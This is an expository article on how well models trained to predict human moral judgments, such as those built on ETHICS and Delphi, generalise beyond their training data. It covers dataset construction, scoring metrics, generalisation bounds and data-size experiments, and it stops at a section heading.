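# How well models trained to predict human moral judgments work outside their training data

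## What a moral judgment model learns, and what counts as unfamiliar

A moral judgment model is a language model trained or prompted to predict how people would morally judge a described situation. It takes a text such as "I kept the money I found" and outputs a verdict ("wrong", "not wrong") or a number on a rating scale. Work of this kind began to grow quickly around 2020. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe the early efforts as treating morality as a prediction problem, where the question was whether a language model could reproduce people's judgments.

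How well a moral judgment model works depends on the situations it is given. Every such model has a training distribution, meaning the real or notional source of its training examples. Researchers normally set part of the data aside before training and report the share of correct predictions on that part, called held-out accuracy. This measures how well the model handles new examples from the same source. People who use the model will eventually give it out-of-distribution cases, which differ from the training data in topic, wording, narrator, population or use. Good held-out accuracy does not establish how well the model will handle those cases, largely because of how researchers collect the examples.

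### Where the examples come from

The best-known collection is ETHICS, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values*. It holds more than 130,000 examples in five parts, four of them named after ideas in moral philosophy.

| Part | What the model must predict | Approximate size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justice | Whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim to deserve something, is reasonable | 27,000 examples |
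| Virtue ethics | Whether a character in a scenario shows a given trait, such as honesty | 40,000 scenario-trait pairs |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a duty attached to a role, is reasonable | 25,000 examples |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it | 23,000 pairs |
| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator clearly should not have done what they did | 21,000 scenarios |

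The commonsense part asks for a plain verdict on someone's conduct, which is closest to what a moral judgment model is for. Its items come from two quite different sources. About 10,000 are one or two sentences long and come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers who passed a qualification test wrote pairs of similarly worded scenarios, one in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and one in which the narrator does not. Five other workers labelled each scenario, and the researchers kept it only if at least four of them agreed. A verdict collected this way, from paid online workers and often by vote, is called a crowdsourced label.

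The other 11,000 items, each one to six paragraphs long, come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict in their lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, the narrator has been out of work for a year, tells family and friends that he has found a job, and spends his days in the public library. The researchers labeled these items by counting the upvotes on each comment that gave a clear verdict. They kept a post only if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95% of them supported the same verdict. They also removed highly political or sexual posts.

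Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the examples deliberately because they wanted clear-cut cases. They avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and they assumed ordinary circumstances, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong even though a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. Both the training and test examples are therefore cases on which people already agreed. Because the filters removed most contested cases, a score on ETHICS gives little information about how a model judges them.

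*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) took about 32,000 stories from the same Reddit forum but kept the divisive ones, and asked models to predict how the votes would split. This better reflects moral opinion in practice, though half of the stories have eight votes or fewer, which is little data for estimating a split.

### Fine-tuning and prompting

Researchers usually start with a language model already trained on a vast body of general text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on the smaller set of examples. For each scenario *s* with recorded verdict *j*, the model assigns that verdict a probability *p*(*j* | *s*). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the sum of −log *p*(*j* | *s*) over all the examples. A confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to this sum, while a confident mistake adds a lot. For the utilitarianism part, the model instead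 gives each situation a single score *U*. Training pushes the score of the situation people found more pleasant, *s*₁, above the score of the other, *s*₂, by reducing −log σ(*U*(*s*₁) − *U*(*s*₂)), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Any feature of the text that helps predict the label reduces this sum, even if it is morally irrelevant. Crowdsourced data tends to contain such irrelevant features by accident. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 400 papers, gives an example from a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. Models could often answer from the second sentence alone, partly because a negation in it was a sign of a contradiction. A held-out test does not expose such a shortcut, because its examples come from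 the same workers under the same instructions and contain the same accidental pattern. ETHICS guards against shortcuts with similarly worded pairs and with a second test set that the researchers filtered to be hard, on which models scored much lower.

Hendrycks and colleagues think their dataset is big enough to probe what a pretrained model already knows about right and wrong, but too small to teach that knowledge reliably. If so, a fine-tuned model's moral knowledge has to come from the general text used in pretraining, and the labelled examples mostly show the model what question it is answering. Their results are consistent with this. With the same labelled examples, BERT-large averaged 56.1% across the dataset's five parts, while RoBERTa-large, which has the same architecture but learned from roughly ten times as much general text, averaged 68.0%. The comparison does not show what would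 happen with fewer labelled examples, or with many more, because it varied only the pretrained model.

The alternative to fine-tuning is prompting, in which a researcher gives a general-purpose model the scenario without retraining it and asks what most people would say, perhaps after showing it a few solved examples. Hendrycks and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with 32 solved examples for the short commonsense items and eight for the long ones. GPT-3 got 73.3% of the ordinary commonsense test right, compared with 90.4% for the fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model.

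Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found the same ordering in a larger project, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They fine-tuned a model called Delphi on 1.7 million judgments pooled from ETHICS and three other collections. Delphi matched 92.8% of the labels on unseen examples from the pool. When prompted without examples, GPT-4 matched 79.5% and GPT-3 matched 60.2%. With examples, GPT-3 matched 82.8%.

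A handful of examples can't have taught GPT-3 much about right and wrong, so a good part of that last jump probably came from picking up how this dataset phrases and sorts its answers. Fine-tuned models get that benefit in full on held-out tests, and may lose it on other data. The prompted models in these comparisons are also several generations old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems. Prompting has its own weakness, because the answer can depend on what else is in the prompt. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Zhang (2026) moved models' judgments by over 30% by adding material with no moral bearing on the case.

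### How to score a prediction

Accuracy is the simplest measure, and it is easy to misread. Suppose that a test has 100 scenarios and that people judged 10 of them wrong and 90 not wrong. Compare three models:

| Model | Wrong acts it catches (of 10) | Innocent acts it condemns (of 90) | Accuracy | MCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers "not wrong" | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Cautious model | 2 | 1 | 91% | 0.33 |
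| Alert model | 8 | 10 | 88% | 0.54 |

The first model has learned nothing and still scores 90%, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. This is called the majority-class rate, and an accuracy score means little without it. The alert model scores below this rate even though it is the only one of the three that finds most of the wrongdoing.

The last column shows the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a score for two-way classification. Write TP for the wrong acts that the model catches, FN for those it misses, FP for the innocent acts it condemns and TN for those it clears. Then

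MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect prediction and around 0 for random guessing. If a model always gives the same answer, the formula gives 0/0, which by convention counts as 0. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) recommends MCC because accuracy can look inflated when one label is much more common than the other, whereas MCC is high only if the model does well in all four categories (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives).

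In ETHICS the commonsense labels are roughly balanced, so guessing gets about 50% and accuracy is a fair measure. The justice, deontology and virtue parts use a stricter rule, which gives a model credit for a group of related items only if it gets all of them right. RoBERTa-large's scores of 90.4% on commonsense morality and 56.7% on justice are therefore not directly comparable. Guessing gets only 6.3% on justice, which is what it would get on groups of four yes-or-no items. A model that got 87% of single items right, with independent errors, would score about 57% on such groups.

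Some studies collect ratings on a scale instead of verdicts. Researchers then average the ratings for each scenario and report the correlation between those averages and the model's numbers, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship. A model that rates every act two points too harshly can still reach 1, because correlation ignores constant errors. Correlation also depends on how much the scenarios vary. If they run from murder to returning a lost wallet, a model can correlate strongly with people while ordering the borderline cases almost at random. Averaging also hides disagreement, since a middling score may mean that nobody minds the act or that half the raters are appalled by it.

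### Predicting a judgment is not endorsing it

None of these measures shows whether the judgments are right. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), an earlier report on Delphi, distinguishes descriptive claims from prescriptive ones. "People think abandoning babies is bad" is a descriptive claim about opinion, which a survey could check, while "Abandoning babies is bad" is prescriptive. A model trained on slaveholders' verdicts might predict them perfectly, but its accuracy would not be evidence that slavery is right. Jiang and colleagues therefore released their judgments without necessarily endorsing them.

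Critics doubt that a model can answer moral questions and still only describe moral opinion. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that a system which outputs "it's wrong" is issuing a norm, whatever its builders call it. They have a point about how people use the output, since someone who reads it gets a verdict and not a survey result. But one can still ask how well a model predicts moral opinion without treating that opinion as the authority on what is right.

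The labels can also be unreliable. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both trained as philosophers, relabelled 100 random items from each of the three parts named after moral theories. They disagreed with the crowd's label on 19% of the utilitarianism pairs and judged that 17% lacked context. The label on each of these pairs records which situation a typical American would find more pleasant, and philosophers have no special authority on that. Still, this much disagreement between two careful readers and the crowd suggests that many labels are noisy, and a model can score well by reproducing the noise.

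### Five kinds of shift

Hupkes and colleagues describe a dataset as a joint distribution, which splits into two factors: *p*(*s*, *j*) = *p*(*s*) × *p*(*j* | *s*). Here *p*(*s*) is how often each kind of text appears, and *p*(*j* | *s*) is how likely people are to give verdict *j* to text *s*. Either can change between training and use. As a running example, imagine a model fine-tuned on short first-person items by American workers, such as "I kept the wallet I found on the bus."

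A shift in topic introduces subjects missing from the training examples. If those examples cover families, shops and neighbours, then "I left two side effects out of the drug trial report" is on an unfamiliar topic. A shift in wording keeps the subject but changes the phrasing, which sometimes changes the correct verdict, as when "until its owner could collect it" is added to "I kept the wallet I found on the bus." A shift in narrator changes who tells the story, as in "A woman on the bus kept my wallet." Every commonsense item in ETHICS is a first-person scenario told by the person being judged, so a model trained only on those items has no labelled examples told by anyone else.

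These changes mainly affect *p*(*s*). Statisticians call it covariate shift when the texts change but people's response to any given text does not. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes this as the best-known type of shift. In principle, a model could cope with it by reading better, because it still has to predict the verdicts of the same people.

A shift in population can change the correct prediction even when the text stays the same. Suppose we collect verdicts on "I moved abroad although my parents asked me to stay" from retired people in Vietnam instead of online workers in Ohio. *p*(*j* | *s*) may change, and if it does, a model that perfectly predicts the Ohio verdict will be wrong. Talat and colleagues argue more generally that such a model at best mimics the population that supplied its data, at the time it supplied them. For ETHICS, that means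 English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain in the spring of 2020, plus the Reddit forum's voters up to then. Hendrycks and colleagues also asked English-speaking workers in India to relabel the short test items, and the majority verdict there matched the original label 93.9% of the time. They suspect that idioms and misunderstandings caused many of the mismatches. The high agreement is only limited reassurance, because the items had already been filtered for consensus.

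Finally, there is a shift in use, where the model's output is used for a different purpose. For example, an office assistant program might give the model a forty-message email thread and send or block the reply depending on the verdict. Nobody has summarized the situation in one sentence, and most threads contain nothing wrong, whereas about half of the training examples did. Few studies have examined this case. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate language models' moral competence and found only one that gave models a raw stream of information from which they had to pick out what mattered. In almost all the others, the morally relevant features of the scenario had already been selected, which the survey compares to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the rest.

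In practice, these shifts tend to occur together. Even within the commonsense part of ETHICS, the short and long items differ in topic, style and who gave the verdicts. If a model's accuracy drops between two such sources, an experimenter can identify which difference caused the drop only by varying one and holding the others constant.

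## What theory guarantees, and where the guarantee stops

Held-out accuracy comes with a conditional mathematical guarantee. Suppose a model predicts 93 of 100 held-out verdicts correctly. Its true accuracy, the share it would get right on an endless supply of scenarios from the same source, could be higher or lower, because those 100 scenarios may happen to be easy or hard. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how likely the measured accuracy is to be far from the true accuracy.

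### The margin around a held-out score

Write *Xᵢ* = 1 if the model gets test item *i* right and 0 if it gets it wrong. The observed accuracy *p̂* is the average of the *n* values, and *p* is the true accuracy. For any positive number *k*, the chance that *p̂* exceeds *p* by *t* or more satisfies

P(*p̂* − *p* ≥ *t*) ≤ e^(−*knt*) × E[e^(*k*(*X*₁ − *p*))] × … × E[e^(*k*(*Xₙ* − *p*))],

where E means the average value. This step needs the items to be independent, since only then does the average of a product equal the product of the averages. Hoeffding showed that each of those averages is at most e^(*k*²/8). The right-hand side is therefore at most e^(−*knt* + *nk*²/8), which is smallest when *k* = 4*t*, where it equals e^(−2*nt*²). The same limit holds for scores that are too low, so

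P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2e^(−2*nt*²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for *t* gives a margin that holds with 95% confidence:

*t* = √(ln(2/0.05) / (2*n*)).

With 100 test items, the margin of error is √(3.69/200), or about 13.6 percentage points. With 1,000 items, it is about 4.3 points. A score of 93% therefore supports a true accuracy of at least 79.4% with 100 items and 88.7% with 1,000. These margins are cautious because they hold whatever the true accuracy is. For a model that is about 93% accurate, the usual normal approximation gives margins of about 5 points for 100 items and 1.6 for 1,000.

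The size of the training set does not appear in the formula, so a model fine-tuned on 200 labels gets the same margin from the same test as one fine-tuned on 200,000. A small collection of labels can still widen the margin indirectly, because a researcher with only 500 labels may be able to spare at most 100 for testing.

Common research practices can widen the margin even when future cases come from the same source. If a model always gets both members of a similarly worded pair in ETHICS right or both wrong, 100 items provide only as much information as 50, for which the margin is 19.2 points. Choosing a model by its test score also widens the margin. If a researcher tries 20 models on the same 100 items and reports the best, the margin has to cover all 20 scores at once, so 2/0.05 in the formula becomes 40/0.05 and the margin is 18.3 points.

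### When new cases come from a different source

Hoeffding's inequality gives no information about scenarios from another source. The best-known result that does is a bound by the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues. Call the old source *S*, the new one *T*, and the model's error rates on them ε_S(*h*) and ε_T(*h*), where *h* is the model. In the form that *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) gives,

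ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½*d*(*S*, *T*) + λ.

Here *d* is a distance between the sources *S* and *T*. The best joint predictor, *h*\*, is the one with the lowest sum of error rates on the two sources, out of all the predictors that the chosen type of model could become, and λ is that sum. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains the distance in terms of disagreement. Any two predictors of the same type disagree at some rate on *S* and at some rate on *T*, and ½*d* is the largest difference between those two rates that any pair can produce.

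For two-way verdicts the proof takes three steps:

1. If *h* gets a new case wrong, then either *h*\* gets it wrong too or the two disagree. So ε_T(*h*) is at most ε_T(*h*\*) plus their rate of disagreement on the new source.
2. By the definition of the distance, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement on the old source plus ½*d*.
3. On the old source they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(*h*) + ε_S(*h*\*).

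Adding these up gives the bound.

Held-out testing estimates ε_S(*h*), but the other two terms are much harder to estimate for moral scenarios. Estimating the distance requires texts from both sources, though not verdicts on them. *Fast Rates by Transferring from Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2014) mentions a large set of unlabelled samples from both sources, but someone about to release a moral judgment model usually has no such sample of the questions people will ask it.

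Even when the texts are available, the distance can be useless for a model as flexible as a language model. For the short and long items in ETHICS, one possible predictor always answers "not wrong", and another answers "wrong" if the text is longer than two sentences and "not wrong" otherwise. They agree on all the short items and disagree on practically all the long ones, so ½*d* is close to 1. The bound then guarantees only that the error on long items is at most about 100%, which is true of any predictor.

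The joint error λ depends on the new verdicts as well as the new texts. If two populations read the same scenarios and disagree about 30% of them, a model that gives one verdict per text must be wrong for at least one population on each disputed scenario, so λ is at least 30%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that when λ is large, no predictor does well on both sources, and there is no hope of finding a good predictor for the new source by training only on the old one.

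The Indian relabelling of the short ETHICS items is an unusually favourable case for the bound. The texts were identical, so the distance is zero. The new labels agreed with 93.9% of the originals, so λ is 6.1%, assuming that some available predictor can reproduce the original labels. A model that errs on 10% of the original labels must then err on at most 16.1% of the Indian ones. But calculating this limit requires the Indian labels, and anyone who has those can test the model on them directly.

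Other bounds have much the same problem. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) replaces λ with the error that one source's labelling rule would make on the other source, but measuring that error also requires new verdicts. Stronger results exist for covariate shift, where only the texts change. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes bounds for classifiers that weight each old example by how common such texts are in the new source. This weighting can correct for a collection with too few workplace scenarios, but it can't do much if the collection has none, because there are no examples to weight.

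### A mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases

In practice a model will probably meet a mixture. Suppose that it is 93% accurate on familiar cases, that 20% of the cases it meets are unfamiliar, and that its accuracy on those is *a*. Its overall accuracy is

0.8 × 93% + 0.2 × *a* = 74.4% + 0.2*a*.

Without any information about *a*, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 74.4% to 94.4%.

| Accuracy on unfamiliar cases | Overall accuracy | Share of all errors that fall on unfamiliar cases |
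| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 74.4% | 78% |
| 50% | 84.4% | 64% |
| 80% | 90.4% | 42% |
| 93% | 93.0% | 20% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 0% |

The width of the range equals the share of unfamiliar cases, so more testing on familiar cases won't narrow it, but labeling even a few unfamiliar ones can narrow it considerably. Verdicts on 100 randomly chosen unfamiliar cases would give *a* to within 13.6 points and hence the overall figure to within 2.7 points, leaving aside any uncertainty about the 93%.

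The model may look tolerable at 84.4% overall, even though its answers to unfamiliar questions are no better than a coin flip (if the two verdicts are equally common).

### What would a representative sample be?

The mixture calculation assumes we know what share of cases is unfamiliar. Talat and colleagues doubt that anyone could know this for morality in general. They argue that a model of *p*(*j* | *s*) can be good only if its training scenarios represent all the situations that require or allow a moral judgment, and that it is unclear how to determine what properties such a sample needs.

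A pollster can draw names at random from a list of adults, but nobody has a list of moral situations to draw from, and it isn't obvious what one entry would be. A year of lying to one's family about having a job could count as a single situation or as one for each conversation. A written scenario also leaves out things that can affect a verdict. In an experiment by Francis and colleagues (2016), cited by Talat and colleagues, people chose differently when they acted out moral dilemmas in virtual reality than when they read them. Whoever writes a scenario has to decide what to include, and there may be no way to settle in advance which context matters.

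Pooling datasets adds less variety than their combined size suggests. Talat and colleagues found that all five datasets used to train the 2021 version of Delphi took at least some of their text from Reddit. Three relied entirely or substantially on the forum that supplied the long ETHICS items.

This objection defeats any claim like "the model is 93% accurate on moral questions", but it is much weaker against a claim about a particular use. An advice website that logs the questions it receives can draw 1,000 of them at random, ask people for verdicts, and apply Hoeffding's inequality. The resulting bound covers that website's users over that period and may go out of date when the users change. The same objection applies to translation programs, which are useful even though nobody can define a representative sample of all sentences worth translating. The objection limits how broadly a score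 applies, but it doesn't establish how well a model does on any given set of new cases.

### The argument that learning human behaviour is intractable

A more ambitious argument is meant to show that failure is certain. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to learn human behaviour from examples. She can draw as many pairs of situation and behaviour as she likes from a distribution *D*, and her data contain no errors or sampling bias. She may use any learning method, present or future, and a program that does the job and is small enough for her to store is guaranteed to exist.

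Her target is also very low. She has to find, with a probability that may be small, a program *A* that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B_s*] ≥ |*B_s*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

*B* is the set of possible behaviours, *B_s* is the set that people might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the situation's description. If one of two possible verdicts is correct, the program needs to be right slightly more than half the time. Its advantage over chance, ε(*n*), may shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than 1/*n^c* for some fixed *c*.

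The proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The task is to decide from labelled samples whether a small, efficient program predicts every label or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, meaning that the resources needed to solve it grow out of reach as the inputs get longer. If an efficient learning method existed, we could run it on the samples several times, test the resulting programs on fresh samples, and answer "perfect" if one of them beat chance. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, so no such method can exist.

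van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the near future will be wrong about human behaviour "in exponentially many situations", however impressive they look. They extend this from the whole of human cognition to broad capacities such as language and reasoning. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, use the theorem against replacing human participants with language models, including in studies of moral judgment. They infer that there must be inputs on which the models fail to respond as people do.

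Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between the theorem and this conclusion. In the informal argument, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. The theorem therefore shows that no efficient method learns every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew in outline. It does not show whether the distribution of human behaviour is hard to learn.

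Some rules for labeling conduct are quick for a computer to apply, but no known method could learn to predict their labels from examples. One such rule labels an act "wrong" whenever a secure cryptographic scrambling of the text describing it ends in 1. No population judges conduct this way. People's verdicts depend on things like harm, promises and intentions, and similar cases usually get similar verdicts.

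Guerzhoy also points out that nothing in the proof is specific to human behaviour. The same reasoning would "prove" that a model cannot learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint. van Rooij and colleagues allow that learning may succeed in trivially simple situations and fail at realistic complexity, so good scores on short test items would not refute them. They cannot answer the brightness example this way, because the rule is easy to learn for images of any size.

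The theorem also rests on assumptions from complexity theory that are widely believed but unproven, such as P ≠ NP. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, thinks relying on them here may beg the question, because evolution is a physical process and it produced creatures with human abilities. This reply seems weaker than the other, because evolution never had to match an existing pattern of human verdicts from samples, which is the task in the theorem.

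The main objection is enough to defeat the argument as it stands. Guerzhoy adds that he has not proved the opposite, and that human behaviour could still be intractable to learn. A measured accuracy of 93% already shows that a model fails on some inputs, so the claim that such inputs must exist adds nothing new. The important questions are how many there are and where they lie.

### From "no guarantee" to "will fail"

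Schröder and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on the theorem. They say it is reasonable to expect a model to generalise when new data come from the same source as the training data, but not otherwise, because there is then no guarantee that it will. They add that language models generalise by similarity of wording, not meaning, a claim that experiments can test.

Ben-David's bound limits how large the error can be, so when the limit is 100%, any error rate is consistent with it. The lack of a guarantee therefore does not by itself make it wrong to expect a model to do well. In the mixture example, we knew nothing about the unfamiliar cases, so we had no more reason to rule out 94.4% than 74.4%.

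The bound is also pessimistic, because the distance *d* comes from whichever pair of predictors makes the two sources look most different, even if training is unlikely to produce either one. The predictor that labeled every text longer than two sentences wrong was enough to make the bound useless for ETHICS. For a particular model *h*, the proof requires only the difference between how often *h* and *h*\* disagree on the old source and on the new one. That difference can be small even when *d* is at its maximum.

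Pretraining is the main reason to think a model might do well on scenarios unlike its labelled data. A scenario about a falsified drug trial may resemble nothing in the fine-tuning set, but the pretraining text probably included news reports, court cases and arguments about research fraud. It also included many stories told in the third person. A bound that treats the labelled data as the "old source" doesn't account for any of this text. RoBERTa-large's lead over BERT-large on ETHICS suggests that pretraining text matters a good deal, at least on held-out items.

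Image recognition offers a parallel. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a finding about networks trained to shrink the distance between two sources of images by making them look alike. The best achievable joint error was much higher with these networks' features than with those of an ordinary pretrained network. Training them to shrink the distance had discarded information useful for both sources that general pretraining had kept.

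Pretraining gives no guarantee either. What people write about research fraud may differ from how they would vote on a particular case, and some populations write little that ends up in the training text. Fine-tuning can also teach a shortcut that works only on the old source, and then the silly predictor is no longer so unlikely. Researchers therefore have to measure how much accuracy a model loses on new cases, and the loss may differ between models and between kinds of shift.

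Schröder and colleagues recommend checking a model against human responses in every new application, which is good advice whatever the experiments show. They also report an objection from Harding and colleagues that if researchers must collect human data to validate the model, they could just use that data instead. The objection holds for a single experiment with 30 scenarios. But for a service that will make a million predictions, 1,000 human verdicts on randomly chosen cases are enough to estimate accuracy to within 4.3 percentage points. That margin applies to average accuracy over the million predictions, so the model could still do very badly on a rare kind of scenario.

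## Experiments that vary the size of the training set

The most detailed evidence on how many labels a moral judgment model needs comes from Delphi, a model that Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned on 1.7 million judgments. They trained versions on between 0.1% and 100% of the data, and tested the finished model on several kinds of new material. Other researchers have reported good results with 80 examples, or with no human labels at all. The studies measured different things, so their findings conflict less than they seem to.

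### How Delphi was built

Jiang and colleagues built Delphi by fine-tuning UNICORN on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their pooled collection of moral judgments. UNICORN is a version of T5-11B, a general language model with 11 billion parameters, that had already been trained further on questions about everyday common sense. They chose it because they thought moral judgments often depend on such knowledge. For example, a model has to know that live wires are dangerous to judge someone who tells a child to touch an electric socket with a coin. But the commonsense training made little difference to accuracy, according to *Can Machines Learn Morality?*. The main held-out accuracy was 93.5% with it and 93.3% without it.

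People made fewer than 1.7 million separate judgments, because the team turned each verdict into several training examples. For instance, it rewrote "change plans if there's a good reason" as a question, then repeated both versions with background added. Dividing the number of examples from each source by the number of versions per verdict leaves roughly 290,000 distinct items. About 478,000 more examples are statements such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", many of which the team produced by automatically reversing a rule that a worker had written.

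The headline accuracy of 92.8% also needs some unpacking. Delphi gives a label and a short phrase, such as "it's rude". For the headline figure, three paid workers looked at each of a random sample of these phrases and voted on whether it was a plausible judgment. Automatic scoring against the recorded labels gives a range of results:

| Held-out task | Delphi | Majority-class rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
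| Is the act bad, or is it good or neutral? | 93.5% | 66.1% |
| Is the act good, neutral or bad? | 80.4% | 40.6% |
| Is this moral statement right? (yes or no) | 98.0% | 50.0% |

The model's error rate triples when it has to separate good acts from neutral ones. Jiang and colleagues reasonably merge the two categories because the boundary is often unclear (eating an apple could count as either). As a result, most of the reported scores measure only how well the model predicts whether people disapprove.

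### Accuracy and the amount of data

To test the effect of training-set size, the team fine-tuned T5-large, a smaller relative of T5-11B, on 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 100% of the training examples. Held-out accuracy rose from 86.9% with 0.1% of the examples (about 1,400) to 93.2% with all 1.39 million. The error rate fell by about half, from 13.1% to 6.8%.

The first 1,400 examples produced most of the gain in accuracy. The full set's 93.2% matches a weighted average of T5-large's scores on the two-way and yes-or-no tasks, and the majority-class rate for that mixture is about 61.5%. The full set therefore gained 31.7 points over that rate, and the smallest set gained 25.4. Accuracy rose slowly after that, with each tenfold increase in examples removing on average about a fifth of the remaining errors. If that trend continued, 14 million examples would still leave an error rate of about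 5.5%.

The variety of the examples mattered as well as their number. In another experiment with T5-large, the team compared two training sets. One held about 97,000 simple situations such as "speaking", identified by the absence of words like "if", "while" and "in", and made up about 7% of the training data. The other was a random 1% of the data, about 14,000 examples, and also included situations with more context, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The model reached 89.7% accuracy when trained on the smaller, mixed set and 87.1% when trained on the larger, simple one. The test contained many situations with context, so the result may not hold on tests of simpler situations.

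All these scores come from held-out Norm Bank examples, so they measure how quickly a model learns that dataset. The curve could look quite different on other material. A model might learn the dataset's phrasing from its first thousand labels and not improve elsewhere with the next million, or the later labels might help most with rare situations that hardly affect the average score.

### Delphi on new material

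Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 test situations by adding context to simple acts. Delphi labeled "ignoring a phone call from my friend" as rude, but as OK when they added "with whom I just had a fight". It also labeled speaking loudly in a library as acceptable when the reason was that the library was on fire, but not when the reason was that the speaker had lied to others about a fire.

Delphi matched people's judgments on 88.7% of the situations. GPT-3 scored 75.4% when its prompt included three solved examples and 72.6% with 30. The paper reports Delphi's lead over the weaker GPT-3 result, 16.1 points; its lead over the better one is 13.3 points. When added context changed people's verdict, Delphi's answer always moved in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases it also moved by the right amount. Delphi could still give many wrong verdicts despite always moving in the right direction,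 because its answer could move too little or start from the wrong place.

This is a good result, though the test items were only mildly novel. The contexts were new, but the situations were still short phrases about everyday life, and the test compared Delphi with the same kind of participants as before. The sample is also small. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 8.4 points for 259 independent items, but these items are not independent, because they come in groups of about ten variations on one act. More importantly, the team chose the situations by hand, so the items are not a statistically representative sample of any wider set of cases.

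The hate-speech experiments are a harder test, because deciding whether a post is hateful differs from judging an act and the team gave Delphi only 100 training examples from each source. One source, DynaHate, has four rounds of increasing difficulty. In the first, people wrote posts designed to fool an existing detector. Later rounds used edited versions of those posts, posts adapted from real online content, and attacks on particular groups. The scores below are macro F1 out of 100. Macro F1 averages performance on hateful and harmless posts, so a model can't do well by ignoring either.

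| Training examples | Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 from round 1 | Delphi | 86.3 | 71.1 | 66.3 | 65.1 |
| 100 from round 1 | T5-11B | 86.7 | 62.0 | 49.9 | 55.3 |
| 100 from each round | Delphi | 88.8 | 81.2 | 79.8 | 77.4 |
| 100 from each round | T5-11B | 87.2 | 79.9 | 74.7 | 73.2 |

After training on 100 examples from round 1, Delphi and plain T5-11B appeared equally good on that round. Delphi's earlier moral training clearly helped on the later rounds, though its score still dropped by 15 to 21 points. Testing only on round 1 would have missed both the benefit and the drop. Adding 300 examples from the later rounds raised Delphi's combined score on them from 67.6 to 79.6, but raised its score on round 1 by only 2.5 points. The improvement therefore came much more from the relevance of the added examples than from their number.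 The later rounds are also harder in themselves, since Delphi did worse on them than on round 1 even after training on all four.

### Why relative gains can mislead

Jiang and colleagues summarise several of these results as percentage gains over the best competing model. These are relative gains, (*a* − *b*)/*b*, where *a* is the new model's score and *b* is the competitor's, so readers can't work out either score from the gain alone.

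After training on round 1 of DynaHate, Delphi scored 67.6 on the unfamiliar later rounds and UNICORN scored 62.3, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 8.51%. The reported gain was 1.31% on Latent Hatred, a set of Twitter posts from hate groups and their followers. Without any training on that source, Delphi got 69.4% right and UNICORN got 68.5%. With 100 Latent Hatred examples, Delphi reached 71.0%. The reported precision and recall imply that about 62% of the test posts carry the same label, so Delphi was seven to nine points more accurate than always choosing the most common label. Delphi did improve on its rivals, but these scores are a weak basis for trusting it on any single post.

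The team also fine-tuned Delphi on 100 examples from each part of ETHICS and reported relative gains of 2.5% to 100.9%. A score that rises from 10% to 20% has a relative gain of 100%, so a large gain can still leave a low score, especially on the parts of ETHICS that score items in groups, where baseline scores can be very low. The gains are good evidence that moral training on one kind of question helps a model learn another from few examples, but not that 100 examples make it accurate. Delphi had already trained on the short commonsense items in ETHICS, so the commonsense part of the test was partly familiar.

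### The case that small sets are enough

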